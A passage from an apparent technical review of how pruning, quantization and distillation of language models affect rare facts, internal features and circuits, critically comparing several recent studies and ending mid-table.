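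In the two datasets with many topics, the number of PIEs in each topic was roughly proportional to its number of documents, except in the most common topics. So pruning changed the answers to difficult items, as Dutta and colleagues' top-margin explanation predicts, but it did not disproportionately affect rare topics.

An earlier experiment did sort tokens by rarity. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, pruned language models, retrained the remaining weights from their starting values, and trained a small classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the model's vectors. They divided the vocabulary into five groups that each made up about a fifth of the original training text, from five very common tokens in the first group to about 600,000 rare ones in the last. Accuracy fell more for each successively rarer group.

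Nikoulina and colleagues point out two possible explanations for this. Pruning may have damaged the vectors of rare words most. Or it may have damaged all vectors equally, and the classifier made up for the damage on words common in its own training data. Only the first explanation would mean that the language model lost its rare knowledge before its other knowledge.

### Popular facts lose a larger share

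Facts are easier to sort by rarity than photographs are, because researchers can count how often people look something up or how often it appears in text. Two 2026 studies of modern language models sorted facts this way and reached opposite conclusions.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 11 methods at various strengths. They tested factual knowledge in 105 combinations of model and setting, with questions from two collections. PopQA has about 14,000 questions, which they divided into three equal groups by how many views the Wikipedia page for the person or thing in the question had. Head-to-Tail has 18,171 questions on films, books, academic work and general knowledge, also in three groups by popularity.

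The main measure is retention, the compressed model's accuracy divided by the intact model's, which von Rad and colleagues also use. Here it is calculated for each group. On PopQA, the least popular group had higher retention than the most popular group in 104 of the 105 settings. The settings are not independent, since they share three models and one set of questions, but the differences were often large. With half the weights removed in a regular pattern, retention was 23 to 40 points above the overall figure for the least popular group and 4 to 14 points below it for the most popular group.

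The differences were much smaller under moderate compression, which Wu and colleagues describe as preserving all three groups at comparable rates. With three common 4-bit quantization methods, every group's retention was within 5.3 points of the overall figure. The pattern was also weaker on Head-to-Tail, where the least popular group retained more in 82 of the 105 settings. The compressed models still answered questions about popular subjects more accurately in most settings, because their accuracy on those questions was much higher before compression.

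Even compression that looked mild made many correct answers wrong. The Llama model lost 22.3% of its previously correct PopQA answers under 4-bit quantization with GPTQ and 22.6% when Wanda removed 30% of its weights. After Wu and colleagues adjusted the model's confidence to match how often it was right, its median confidence in the answers that GPTQ had made wrong was still between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on the group, so a user would get little warning that the model had lost a fact.

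### Rare answers fail first

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, by Zhixiang Wang and Ulas Bagci, finds that facts with rare answers fail first. The study covers eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and 16 tasks, including arithmetic, capital cities, science questions and parts of MMLU. Wang and Bagci damaged each model in seven ways. Three were compression methods (Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ), and four were random changes: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons and removing random layers. They wrote down most of their predictions and pass marks in advance, a practice called preregistration.

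They first correct each score for guessing. If $a(0)$ is the intact model's accuracy, $a(d)$ its accuracy after damage $d$, and $\kappa$ the accuracy of guessing, the share of ability that remains is

$$c = \frac{a(d) - \kappa}{a(0) - \kappa} \approx e^{-n\,h(d)}$$

On a test with four options, a fall from 85% to 55% leaves (55 − 25)/(85 − 25), or half, of the ability. The right-hand side is a formula fitted to the results, where $h(d)$ is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks, and $n$ is the fragility of the task. If some amount of damage leaves 80% of the ability on a task with fragility 1, it leaves 64% on a task with fragility 2 and 17% on one with fragility 8. The formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation, depending on the model and the kind of damage.

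Within a model, the tasks had much the same order of fragility under any two kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order under a compression method was also similar to the order under random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875, or 0.727 without the four tasks at the extremes.

If rare capabilities depend on low-scoring weights, Wanda, which removes those weights first, should damage different tasks than random deletion does. They apparently damage the same tasks at different rates. Random deletion covered the full range of damage by removing at most 24% of the weights, while Wanda could remove up to 75%. The importance scores did identify weights that matter less, but these weights seem to contribute a little to everything. The 16 tasks are all fairly common, though, so a rare capability that depended on the low-scoring weights could have failed without affecting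 the order in which these tasks failed.

### What makes a task or fact fragile

Wang and Bagci identify three properties that affect how early something fails. One is the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong answer in the intact model. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. In six of seven models, the margin predicted fragility better than the intact model's accuracy did, so difficulty alone does not explain why a task is fragile.

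They also derive how fragility should depend on the margin. Suppose that an item has margin $m$ and that damage shifts the margin by a random amount $\sigma(d)\,\xi$, where $\sigma(d)$ grows with the damage and $\xi$ is random noise. The model still answers correctly if

$$m + \sigma(d)\,\xi > 0$$

so the chance of a correct answer depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma(d)$. But in the fitted formula, $-\log c$ is the product of a number for the task and a number for the damage. A function of a ratio can be such a product only if it is a power of the ratio. For a task with a typical margin $\mu$, this gives

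$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}$$

The median estimate of $\beta over the eight models was 1.95, close to the value of 2 expected if $h(d)$ grew with the variance of the noise. With $\beta = 2$, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile, so damage that would have left 80% of the ability leaves only 41%. But the estimates for individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, and Wang and Bagci tried this analysis after seeing the data.

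How often an answer occurs in text is the property most directly relevant to rare knowledge. Wang and Bagci counted occurrences in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens, and compared the counts with how often each fact survived damage to the model. They included only facts that the intact model knew. For the capitals of 78 countries, they counted how often the country and its capital occurred together, and the median correlation with survival was 0.42. For SciQ, a set of science questions that the models answered in their own words, they counted only the answer, and the correlation was 0.38. Both correlations were positive in all eight models.

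The control task was to look up three-digit codes in the prompt, which takes no memory of facts. A code's frequency in Dolma barely predicted whether the model still copied it correctly (correlation 0.08). The effect on facts therefore doesn't seem to come from a general difficulty writing rare strings.

These correlations are moderate. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ranking of facts. When Wang and Bagci compared the top and bottom quarters for each property, retention of the original ability was 17 points higher for the most familiar answers than for the least familiar ones. The gap was 33 points between tasks with large and small margins, and 42 points between the easiest and hardest formats.

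The facts tested were not very rare. After correcting an error in the search index, which raised the correlation for capitals to 0.48, Wang and Bagci found that even Bulgaria and Sofia occur together 541,362 times in Dolma. The result may not extend to much rarer facts, and the study probably excluded most of those by testing only facts the intact model knew.

The answer format had the largest effect. The models had to choose from a list, write the bare answer, write it in JSON (a structured text format), or write it twice. Compared with choosing from a list, writing the bare answer was 1.4 times as fragile under compression, writing it in JSON was 2.1 times as fragile, and writing it twice was 6.5 times as fragile. Most of the extra failures in the last format were failures to follow the template. In a median of 69% of cases where a damaged model failed to write the answer twice, it could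 still write it correctly once. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore miss failures that affect users who need the model to write the fact, and a strict template can count a fact as lost when the model can still produce it. Developers can distinguish lost facts from formatting failures by asking the same questions in several formats.

### Forecasting the losses

If every model loses its capabilities in a similar order, a developer could forecast the losses. Wang and Bagci measured each task's fragility under random damage, then tested a compressed model on four tasks to estimate how much compression had damaged it. They used these measurements to predict its accuracy on the other 12 tasks.

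| Basis of the forecast | Median error in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same model's fragilities under random damage | 0.110–0.118 |
| Fragilities borrowed from other model families | 0.117–0.125 |
| Every capability loses the same share | 0.200–0.213 |

Developers who judge each capability by the average are making roughly the assumption in the last row. Their estimates would typically be off by 20 or 21 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for a forecast from the model's own fragilities. Fragilities borrowed from other models did almost as well, which suggests that the order in which capabilities fail depends largely on the tasks.

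But an error of 11 points is far too large to certify that a capability is intact. The forecasts also cover compression strong enough to remove at least a tenth of the typical ability, while developers worry most about hidden losses when the average has hardly changed. Under milder compression, the forecast losses still correlated with the actual ones at 0.55 to 0.65, which could help a developer decide what to test first.

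Facts that survived random damage also tended to survive compression, with median correlations of 0.69 for Wanda, 0.71 for SparseGPT and 0.58 for GPTQ. The frequency of the answer predicted survival less well (0.23 to 0.37), and the margin of the individual fact predicted it least well (0.09 to 0.13). This last result fits poorly with the theory of margins, possibly because Wang and Bagci measured each margin against the wrong options on a list, while a model that writes its own answer can choose any word.

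They also tested three signals for predicting losses without using correct answers. One was the rise in perplexity on a fixed text. A formula based on this rise in seven models predicted the eighth model's loss less accurately than guessing the mean loss would have. The best signal, the rate of template failures, explained 38% of the variation, below the 50% they had required.

### The predictions that failed

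Wang and Bagci discuss four failed predictions that limit their conclusions.

- They expected different models to lose tasks in the same order under each compression method. For Wanda and SparseGPT the median correlations between models were 0.92 and 0.93, but for GPTQ the figure was 0.095, practically no agreement.
- Long answers did not follow the order reliably. In four models, they compared adding noise with Wanda pruning on maths reasoning, code, instruction following and function calling. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same rank, and the test required 12.
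- When they assumed that guessing never helps with written answers, choosing was more robust than writing in only five of the eight models. They had required seven.
- They had required a forecasting error of at most 0.10, and all three compression methods missed it.

The last failure may be weak evidence about the forecasts, since two runs of the same random damage at the same strength differed by 0.117. The failure on long answers is more serious here, because maths reasoning became more fragile under pruning than under noise in three of the four models. The kind of damage therefore seems to matter for some capabilities. If checking a drug interaction requires several steps of reasoning, the order of failure found for short answers may not apply to it.

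Seven more of the preregistered tests failed or could not meet their criteria. Three were attempts to explain why some formats are so fragile. Another required forecasts based on a model's own fragilities to be at least 10% more accurate than forecasts based on borrowed ones, but the improvement was only 3% to 5%.

### Whether both results can be right

Wang and Bagci offer two reasons why Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The first is that the studies measured different kinds of rarity. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of their subject, whereas Wang and Bagci sorted them by the frequency of the answer. A question about which country a tiny village is in has an obscure subject but may have a common answer, such as "France".

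The capitals allow a partial test of this explanation, because the country and its capital each have their own frequency. Among countries mentioned equally often, facts about those with more frequently mentioned capitals survived better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.70. Among capitals mentioned equally often, the frequency of the country, which is the subject of the fact, had no clear effect in this task, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.18.

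The second reason is that a ratio of accuracies mixes facts the model forgot with answers it newly got right. This can reverse a comparison, as in the following example with invented numbers.

| | Obscure facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right before compression | 100 | 400 |
| Lost | 40 | 120 |
| Gained | 20 | 10 |
| Right after compression | 80 | 290 |
| Net retention | 80% | 72.5% |
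| Share of known facts lost | 40% | 30% |

The model forgot 40% of the obscure facts it had known and 30% of the popular ones, but net retention was higher for the obscure facts because it also counts newly correct answers. In each group, the model correctly answered about 2% of the questions it had previously failed. This added 20 right answers to the original 100 for obscure facts, but only 10 to the original 400 for popular ones.

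The real groups were similarly unequal. The intact Llama model answered 26% of PopQA correctly and scored about 30 points higher on the most popular group than on the other two. This implies an accuracy of roughly 46% on the most popular group and 16% on each of the others. New right answers on 2% of the questions in each group would add about 12 points to retention in the least popular group but only 4 points in the most popular.

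Such gains need not reflect knowledge, because a damaged model that calls every unfamiliar person a politician will be right about some of them. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models drift towards familiar answers. In more than half of the cases where a model wrongly named another capital from the test, that capital occurs more frequently than the right one.

However, Wu and colleagues also measured how many previously correct answers the models lost, which excludes gains from newly correct answers. Their printed formula divides by all the questions in a group, but they report losses of up to 99.4% for the Llama model, which originally answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. The figures must therefore be shares of the answers that were correct before compression. By this measure, the most popular group on PopQA still lost more than the least popular one in 93 of 105 settings.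 With 5% of its layers removed, the Llama model lost 19.1% of its correct answers about the least popular subjects and 38% to 40% of those in the other two groups.

So counting only known facts, as in the invented example, doesn't explain the PopQA result. Counting this way does matter on Head-to-Tail, where the most popular group lost more in 48 of the 105 settings, or about half. Whatever protects obscure subjects on PopQA seems to depend partly on the questions.

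Default answers might still explain this result. If the intact model was already guessing "politician" and happened to be right, the answer counts as a known fact and survives as long as the model keeps making the same guess. The few obscure facts a model gets right may also be unusually likely to survive, for instance because the answer can be guessed from the subject's name.

Nobody has yet tested these explanations on the questions in dispute. Wang and Bagci offer a way to reconcile their result with that of Wu and colleagues, but acknowledge that they did not analyse the other group's data. The obvious test would be to count how often each PopQA answer occurs in training text, set aside the questions that a default guess can answer, and sort the rest separately by subject popularity and by answer frequency.

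Until someone does this, a developer who wants to check rare knowledge should vary how rare both the subject and the answer are. Both studies give some reason to expect the model to keep a fact with a rare subject and a common answer, such as that an obscure drug's main risk is bleeding. A test set made up only of obscure drugs could miss the loss of rare facts about common drugs, such as that one occasionally causes an unusual syndrome.

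## What changes inside pruned models

Testing whether a model still knows a rare fact requires a question about that fact. Some researchers instead compare the internal computations of intact and compressed models, often on ordinary text. This comparison could reveal damage to abilities that nobody thought to test.

### Features, firing rates and circuits

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that translates a model's internal vectors into units that are easier to read. It takes the vector $h$ that the model computes for a token at some layer and calculates

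$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Training brings $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping nearly all the numbers in $z$ at zero. Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's direction, the pattern it adds to $\hat{h}$. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as legal terminology. A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. A circuit is a group of components that together perform one identifiable task, such as choosing which of two names should come next.

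### Rare features seem to survive best

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on intact and pruned versions of three models with 1 or 2 billion weights. They pruned by magnitude and with Wanda, removing up to 60% of the weights without retraining. They counted a feature of the intact model as surviving if its direction and one from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also sorted the intact model's features into five equal groups by firing rate.

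| Model and pruning | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, pruned | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 | 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64.2 | 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |
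| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |

In 11 of 17 combinations of model, method and sparsity, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest group of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features are easy to disturb because they depend on weights that many features share, while rare features depend on more specialised sets of weights.

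Taken at face value, this is evidence against two assumptions behind the worry about averages: that rare capabilities depend on low-importance components, and that compression destroys them. It also seems to conflict with Wang and Bagci's finding that models fail first on facts with rare answers. However, there are several reasons to doubt that the matches measure what the model can still do.

### Problems with the matching

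When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. They argue that this low overlap makes their main result more convincing, because 50% to 80% of features matched between intact and lightly pruned models.

But the comparison between intact and pruned models may not be fair. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference. If both autoencoders started from that seed, their features began with identical directions, and some could match simply because training had not moved them far. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that directions can stay close to their random start long after most of the improvement in reconstruction. After about 12,000 steps, a tenth of one autoencoder's training, the typical cosine similarity with the starting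 direction was still around 0.8. Borobia and colleagues trained for at most 20,000 steps, with a learning rate a quarter as high.

A shared starting point could also explain why rare features matched best. In the type of autoencoder the researchers used, training adjusts a feature's direction only on tokens where the feature fires. Rare features are therefore adjusted less often and would tend to stay closer to where they began.

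Other studies of seeds fit this explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that longer training increases the overlap between seeds and that larger autoencoders overlap less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. With the same threshold of 0.7, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in another about 75% of the time. Features that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did. Rare features therefore seem harder to match across seeds than common ones.

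Borobia and colleagues could use their existing autoencoders to test whether a shared seed explains why rare features survive pruning better than common ones. They would match an intact model's features from one seed with a pruned model's features from another. If rare features still survived better, the shared seed could not be the reason.

Feature survival should also be interpreted with caution because many features can count as survivors in a model that can no longer predict text usefully. After Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, the model's perplexity rose from 64.2 to 34,020, yet 65.2% of its rarest features counted as survivors. Even if those directions still exist in the model, they can't have much of their former effect.

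The number of surviving features also did not track the quality of the model. With 30% of Gemma 3's weights removed, 66.9% of all features survived Wanda pruning and 52.1% survived magnitude pruning, but perplexity was much worse under Wanda (822, compared with 333). The light Wanda pruning of Llama in the first row of the table is more relevant to hidden losses, because perplexity hardly rose. Rare features survived better there too, but the doubt about the shared start still applies.

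Borobia and colleagues tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's output. They deleted the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, one at a time, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The average effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2%, so a feature's survival did not predict how much it affected the output.

This null result may be due more to the procedure than to the features. The experiment deleted a feature by replacing the model's vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus that feature. The output was then apparently compared with that of the unmodified model. In Gemma 3, the reconstruction missed 37% of the variance in the intact model's vectors, which would change the output even if no feature were deleted. That error is the same whichever feature is deleted and could easily obscure the effect of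 deleting it. Comparing the output with and without the feature, using the reconstruction both times, would isolate the feature's effect.

### Keeping the autoencoder fixed

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training one autoencoder on the intact model and applying it unchanged to the compressed one. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, worked out when this should succeed. Suppose pruning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, and the layer's input is $x$. They derive an upper limit on the autoencoder's error that rises with

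$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2$$

which is the average squared change in the layer's output. Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs and so controls this quantity less well than Wanda or SparseGPT does. In tests on four models, Gupte and colleagues report that magnitude pruning did distort features most, and that the middle layers were the most sensitive under all three methods.

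Like Wanda's scores, $\varepsilon^2$ gives little weight to rare inputs, so destroying a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would hardly change it. Gupte and colleagues similarly warn that an overall reconstruction score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of features behaving incorrectly. In an extreme case, a ready-made autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the intact Gemma 3 and only 2.4% in the ruined model, after Wanda had removed half the weights.

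Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, therefore scored each feature separately by running the intact and compressed models on the same tokens and correlating the feature's activations in the two. Duan classified a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was lower. The following table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

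| Compression | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |
| 16% of weights pruned by magnitude | +6.1% | 38.6% | 61.2% | 0.2% |

With 7 bits, perplexity improved although nearly a fifth of the features had degraded, so a developer who looked only at perplexity would conclude that nothing had been lost. When Duan recalculated perplexity with more context for each token, it improved with 6 bits too.

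Duan chose the level of pruning to give roughly the same perplexity as 6-bit quantization. The two methods damaged much the same features, and their rankings of features by damage had a correlation of 0.98. In Gemma, 48.7% of features failed to survive quantization and 61.4% failed to survive pruning. The reported overlap is about as large as those figures allow, so nearly every feature that failed to survive quantization also failed to survive pruning. This makes it less likely that pruning threatens a special set of features that quantization leaves alone, at least when the pruning is this light.

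Simple statistics from the intact model predicted which features would survive 6-bit quantization. The best single predictor was a feature's peak activation. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Answers with large margins similarly tend to survive compression, since in both cases a strong signal can withstand more noise.

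Rarer features also survived both quantization and pruning better than frequent ones. A shared starting point can't explain this, because each model had only one autoencoder. This result is therefore better evidence than the matching experiment that moderately rare features withstand compression.

But Duan left out every feature that fired on 0.1% of tokens or fewer. That excluded 56% of Gemma's features and 83% of those in Pythia, a much smaller model that Duan also tested. Some of the excluded features may never fire, but a feature that a rare capability needs on one token in 10,000 would also be excluded. The study therefore doesn't show how pruning affects such features.

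The share of features that survive also depends heavily on the threshold for counting a feature as surviving. For Pythia with 6-bit weights, it was 80% with a threshold of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. The share depends on the layer as well. At an earlier layer of the same model, 99.95% of features survived with the usual threshold of 0.9. Duan describes the pattern as holding at both layers, but someone who inspected only the earlier one would have found almost no damage.

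The perplexity figures are also suspect, because the intact Gemma's perplexity was 459, or 46 with more context, which is very high for a model of this kind. Something in the set-up may have impaired the model, and rounding the weights may have happened to offset part of the impairment. If so, the improvement might not appear in a model that was working normally.

Duan also did not test whether the degraded features affected performance on any task. A correlation of 0.8 shows that a feature behaves differently, but the model may still give the same answers, so the correlation, like a high flip rate, does not show that the model lost a capability.

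### A circuit with all its heads and the wrong answer

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) studies an ability that researchers had already traced to specific model components. GPT-2 can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that a circuit of 26 attention heads produces this ability. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to suppress "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

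The researchers made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2 by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of its attention heads or its feed-forward neurons, chosen at random or by the size of their weights. They tested each version on 300 sentences with two names. They also tested a second circuit, which completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The next table covers the versions with 30% removed, with perplexity measured on a collection of simple stories.

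| Version | Accuracy on names | Accuracy on years | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94.8% | 94.0% | 11.5 |
| Heads, by weight size | 51.4% | 66.1% | 23.4 |
| Heads, at random | 36.4% | 49.9% | 140.1 |
| Neurons, by weight size | 17.7% | 0.2% | 74.6 |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6% | 33.8% | 102.1 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give 50%, so the model with neurons removed by weight size was systematically picking the wrong one. All 26 heads were still in place because this kind of pruning removes only neurons. In the intact model, the name movers raised the score of the right name relative to the wrong one by 3.58, but in the pruned model they lowered it by 1.10. One name mover in the pruned model gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the right one. The heads apparently still copied names, but without the removed neurons they received misleading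 information about which name to copy.

This clearly shows that a component can survive pruning but no longer perform its function, which is also a risk with the surviving features in Borobia and colleagues' study. It's weaker evidence that ordinary tests miss such damage. This model had lower perplexity than the one with randomly removed heads, although it did worse on both tasks. But its perplexity was still more than six times the intact model's, so few developers would have accepted it. Its 17.7% accuracy would also be hard to overlook if the benchmark included the task. That score was enough to detect the failure, though inspecting the circuit explained why it happened.

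The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which neurons the experiment removed. In the method description, they are the ones with the smallest weights, but the discussion attributes the results to the loss of those with the largest. If the second account is right, the reversal is not evidence about the low-importance tail. The two pruning methods also differed in how they chose neurons across layers. Magnitude pruning ranked neurons across the whole model, while random pruning removed the same share from every layer. Magnitude pruning may therefore have nearly emptied one layer, which could explain the difference in results.

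The results for attention heads bear more directly on the tail. Faumi and Sumanathilaka scored each head by the size of the weights it uses to decide where to attend, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. At 50% sparsity, this had removed all the name movers, their backups and a third group of heads that write to the output, which means much of the circuit was in the low-importance tail. Accuracy on names fell to 45.7%, yet perplexity was 41.2, the lowest of the four versions at that sparsity. The ability is tail-dependent under this score, but it is not rare, since stories often mention two people.

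GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and larger models may have more backup components. The pruning method was also cruder than Wanda or SparseGPT, and no retraining followed to repair the damage.

### From damaged features to lost capabilities

Inspection with a fixed autoencoder requires text that activates the relevant feature, but not test questions with known answers. A sample of ordinary text may include no such text, but a hospital could supply medical records or pharmacology articles instead of writing and marking a test on drug interactions.

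The autoencoder must also contain the feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, whose firing rates ranged from about one in 16 to one in 300,000. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most frequent features, even though they explained 71% of the variance. Rare features contribute so little to the total that an autoencoder may miss them, just as an average score does.

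Even a feature with a convincing description may not be a unit that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real models while keeping the feature directions close to random values. These autoencoders averaged 0.88 on automatic tests of how well descriptions predicted when features fired, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. A feature that seems to represent drug names could therefore degrade without affecting the model's knowledge of drugs.

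None of these studies used internal damage to predict which capability would fail and then tested the prediction. Duan predicted changes in features but not in answers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka came closest to linking internal damage to a lost capability. They explained that pruning neurons by weight size almost completely destroyed the ability because the year circuit relies mostly on feed-forward blocks. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it depended on a circuit that other researchers had already mapped. For an unmapped capability, the features that change most on relevant text can suggest what to test, but only a test can show whether the model still has the capability.

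## What distilled students keep and lose

Checking which components survived compression makes sense only if the compressed model still contains much of the original. A student that starts from random weights has none of the original's components and learns only from the teacher's probabilities. How much it learns depends on the transfer set, the student's size and how well the training works.

### How much a rare ability adds to the loss

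In the first Minitron paper, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, average the divergence between teacher and student over all the tokens in a text. Suppose a share $f$ of the tokens in the transfer set require a particular ability. If the average divergence is $D_r$ on those tokens and $D_o$ on the others, the loss is

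$$\mathcal{L} = f D_r + (1-f) D_o$$

This is the same kind of weighted sum as an average benchmark score. The ability contributes $f D_r$ to the loss, and its influence on each training step shrinks by the same factor:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = f\,\nabla D_r + (1-f)\,\nabla D_o$$

Muralidharan and colleagues pruned a model from 15 to 8 billion weights and retrained it on 1.8 billion tokens, which brought the loss down to 0.37. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a rare ability, and the student's divergence from the teacher on those tokens is 5. This is roughly the divergence when the teacher is certain of the next token and the student gives it a probability of 0.7%. The student has almost entirely lost the ability, yet this adds only 0.0005 to the loss, about 0.1% of the total.

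A student can fail to learn the ability for two reasons. If $f$ is zero, the transfer set provides no direct training signal for it, and the remedy is to add suitable examples. If $f$ is small but positive, a large enough student could in principle match the teacher everywhere, because both divergences can fall to zero. But a student that is too small must trade one divergence off against the other. Lowering $D_r$ by 5 improves the loss only as much as lowering $D_o$ by 0.0005, so training will tend to use the limited capacity for common text.

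More data fixes only the first problem. Doubling the transfer set without changing its mix leaves $f$ and the compromise unchanged. Adding more examples of the rare ability raises $f$, but if the student has no spare capacity, it has to get worse at something else. A developer can tell the two causes apart by changing the transfer set while keeping the student's size fixed, then changing the size while keeping the transfer set fixed.

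A student can sometimes keep a capability even when $f = 0$. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they corrected its bias against giving that answer. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had presumably shown which of them looked a little like a 3. An isolated fact, such as an unusual drug interaction, is probably harder to infer from the teacher's answers to other questions.

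### Equal accuracy, different answers

Training can also fail when the data and the student's size are adequate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) showed this with image classifiers. Its main measure was agreement, the share of test items on which teacher and student give the same answer, right or wrong. In several experiments the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a lack of capacity couldn't explain a mismatch.

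One such pair learned to classify images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher was right on 70.5% of the test images, but the student gave the same answer as the teacher on only 77.2%. If the two were equally accurate, images that the teacher got right and the student got wrong could make up as much as 11.4% of the test set, with an equal share that only the student got right. Any other disagreements would be cases where both were wrong but gave different answers.

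In a similar experiment, the student did not match the teacher even on its own training images. They agreed on 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students at different points along a straight line from random weights to the teacher's weights. Students that started at least 37.5% of the way along reached nearly 100% agreement, so a good solution existed, but ordinary training from random weights did not reach it. On the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits, a small student with plenty of examples did reach 99% agreement.

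This may be one advantage of pruning a model before distilling into it. Muralidharan and colleagues trained students on the same 1.8 billion tokens and measured a loss of 0.37 to 0.49 for pruned students and 2.34 for one with random starting weights. Much more training might have closed the gap, but it would have used up the computation that the method was meant to save.

Two accurate models agree on most easy items, so high agreement alone doesn't prove that a student copied its teacher faithfully. Stanton and colleagues checked this by training some students on an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

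Later studies differ on whether students that copy their teachers more closely perform better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, when students had the same architecture as their teachers, higher agreement between the two went with larger gains from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically non-significant correlation between agreement and student performance. The correlation was negative on two sets of maths word problems. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a student has kept its teacher's particular strengths.

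### Pruning, quantization and distillation on the same tests

Von Rad and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the three kinds of compression. They removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with Wanda or SparseGPT. Separately, they quantized each model to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ, and quantized both weights and activations to 8 bits with SmoothQuant.

Von Rad and colleagues tested three distilled students that other researchers had released. Two were Minitron models made from Llama. Minitron-Depth has half the original layers, while Minitron-Width keeps all the layers but narrows them. The third, Low-Rank Clone, was made from Qwen by learning how to project the teacher's weights into smaller matrices instead of deleting some of them, which they call soft pruning. All three students inherit something from their teacher's weights, so the comparison does not cover students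 that start from random weights.

The table gives each compressed model's score as a percentage of the intact model's.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Instruction following | Refusing misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda | 84 | 68 | 40 | 73 | 90 |
| Llama, SparseGPT | 86 | 74 | 48 | 88 | 92 |
| Llama, AWQ | 100 | 96 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama, GPTQ | 100 | 90 | 81 | 89 | 102 |
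| Llama, SmoothQuant | 97 | 82 | 88 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama, Minitron-Depth | 92 | 66 | 47 | 49 | 41 |
| Llama, Minitron-Width | 95 | 65 | 61 | 45 | 41 |
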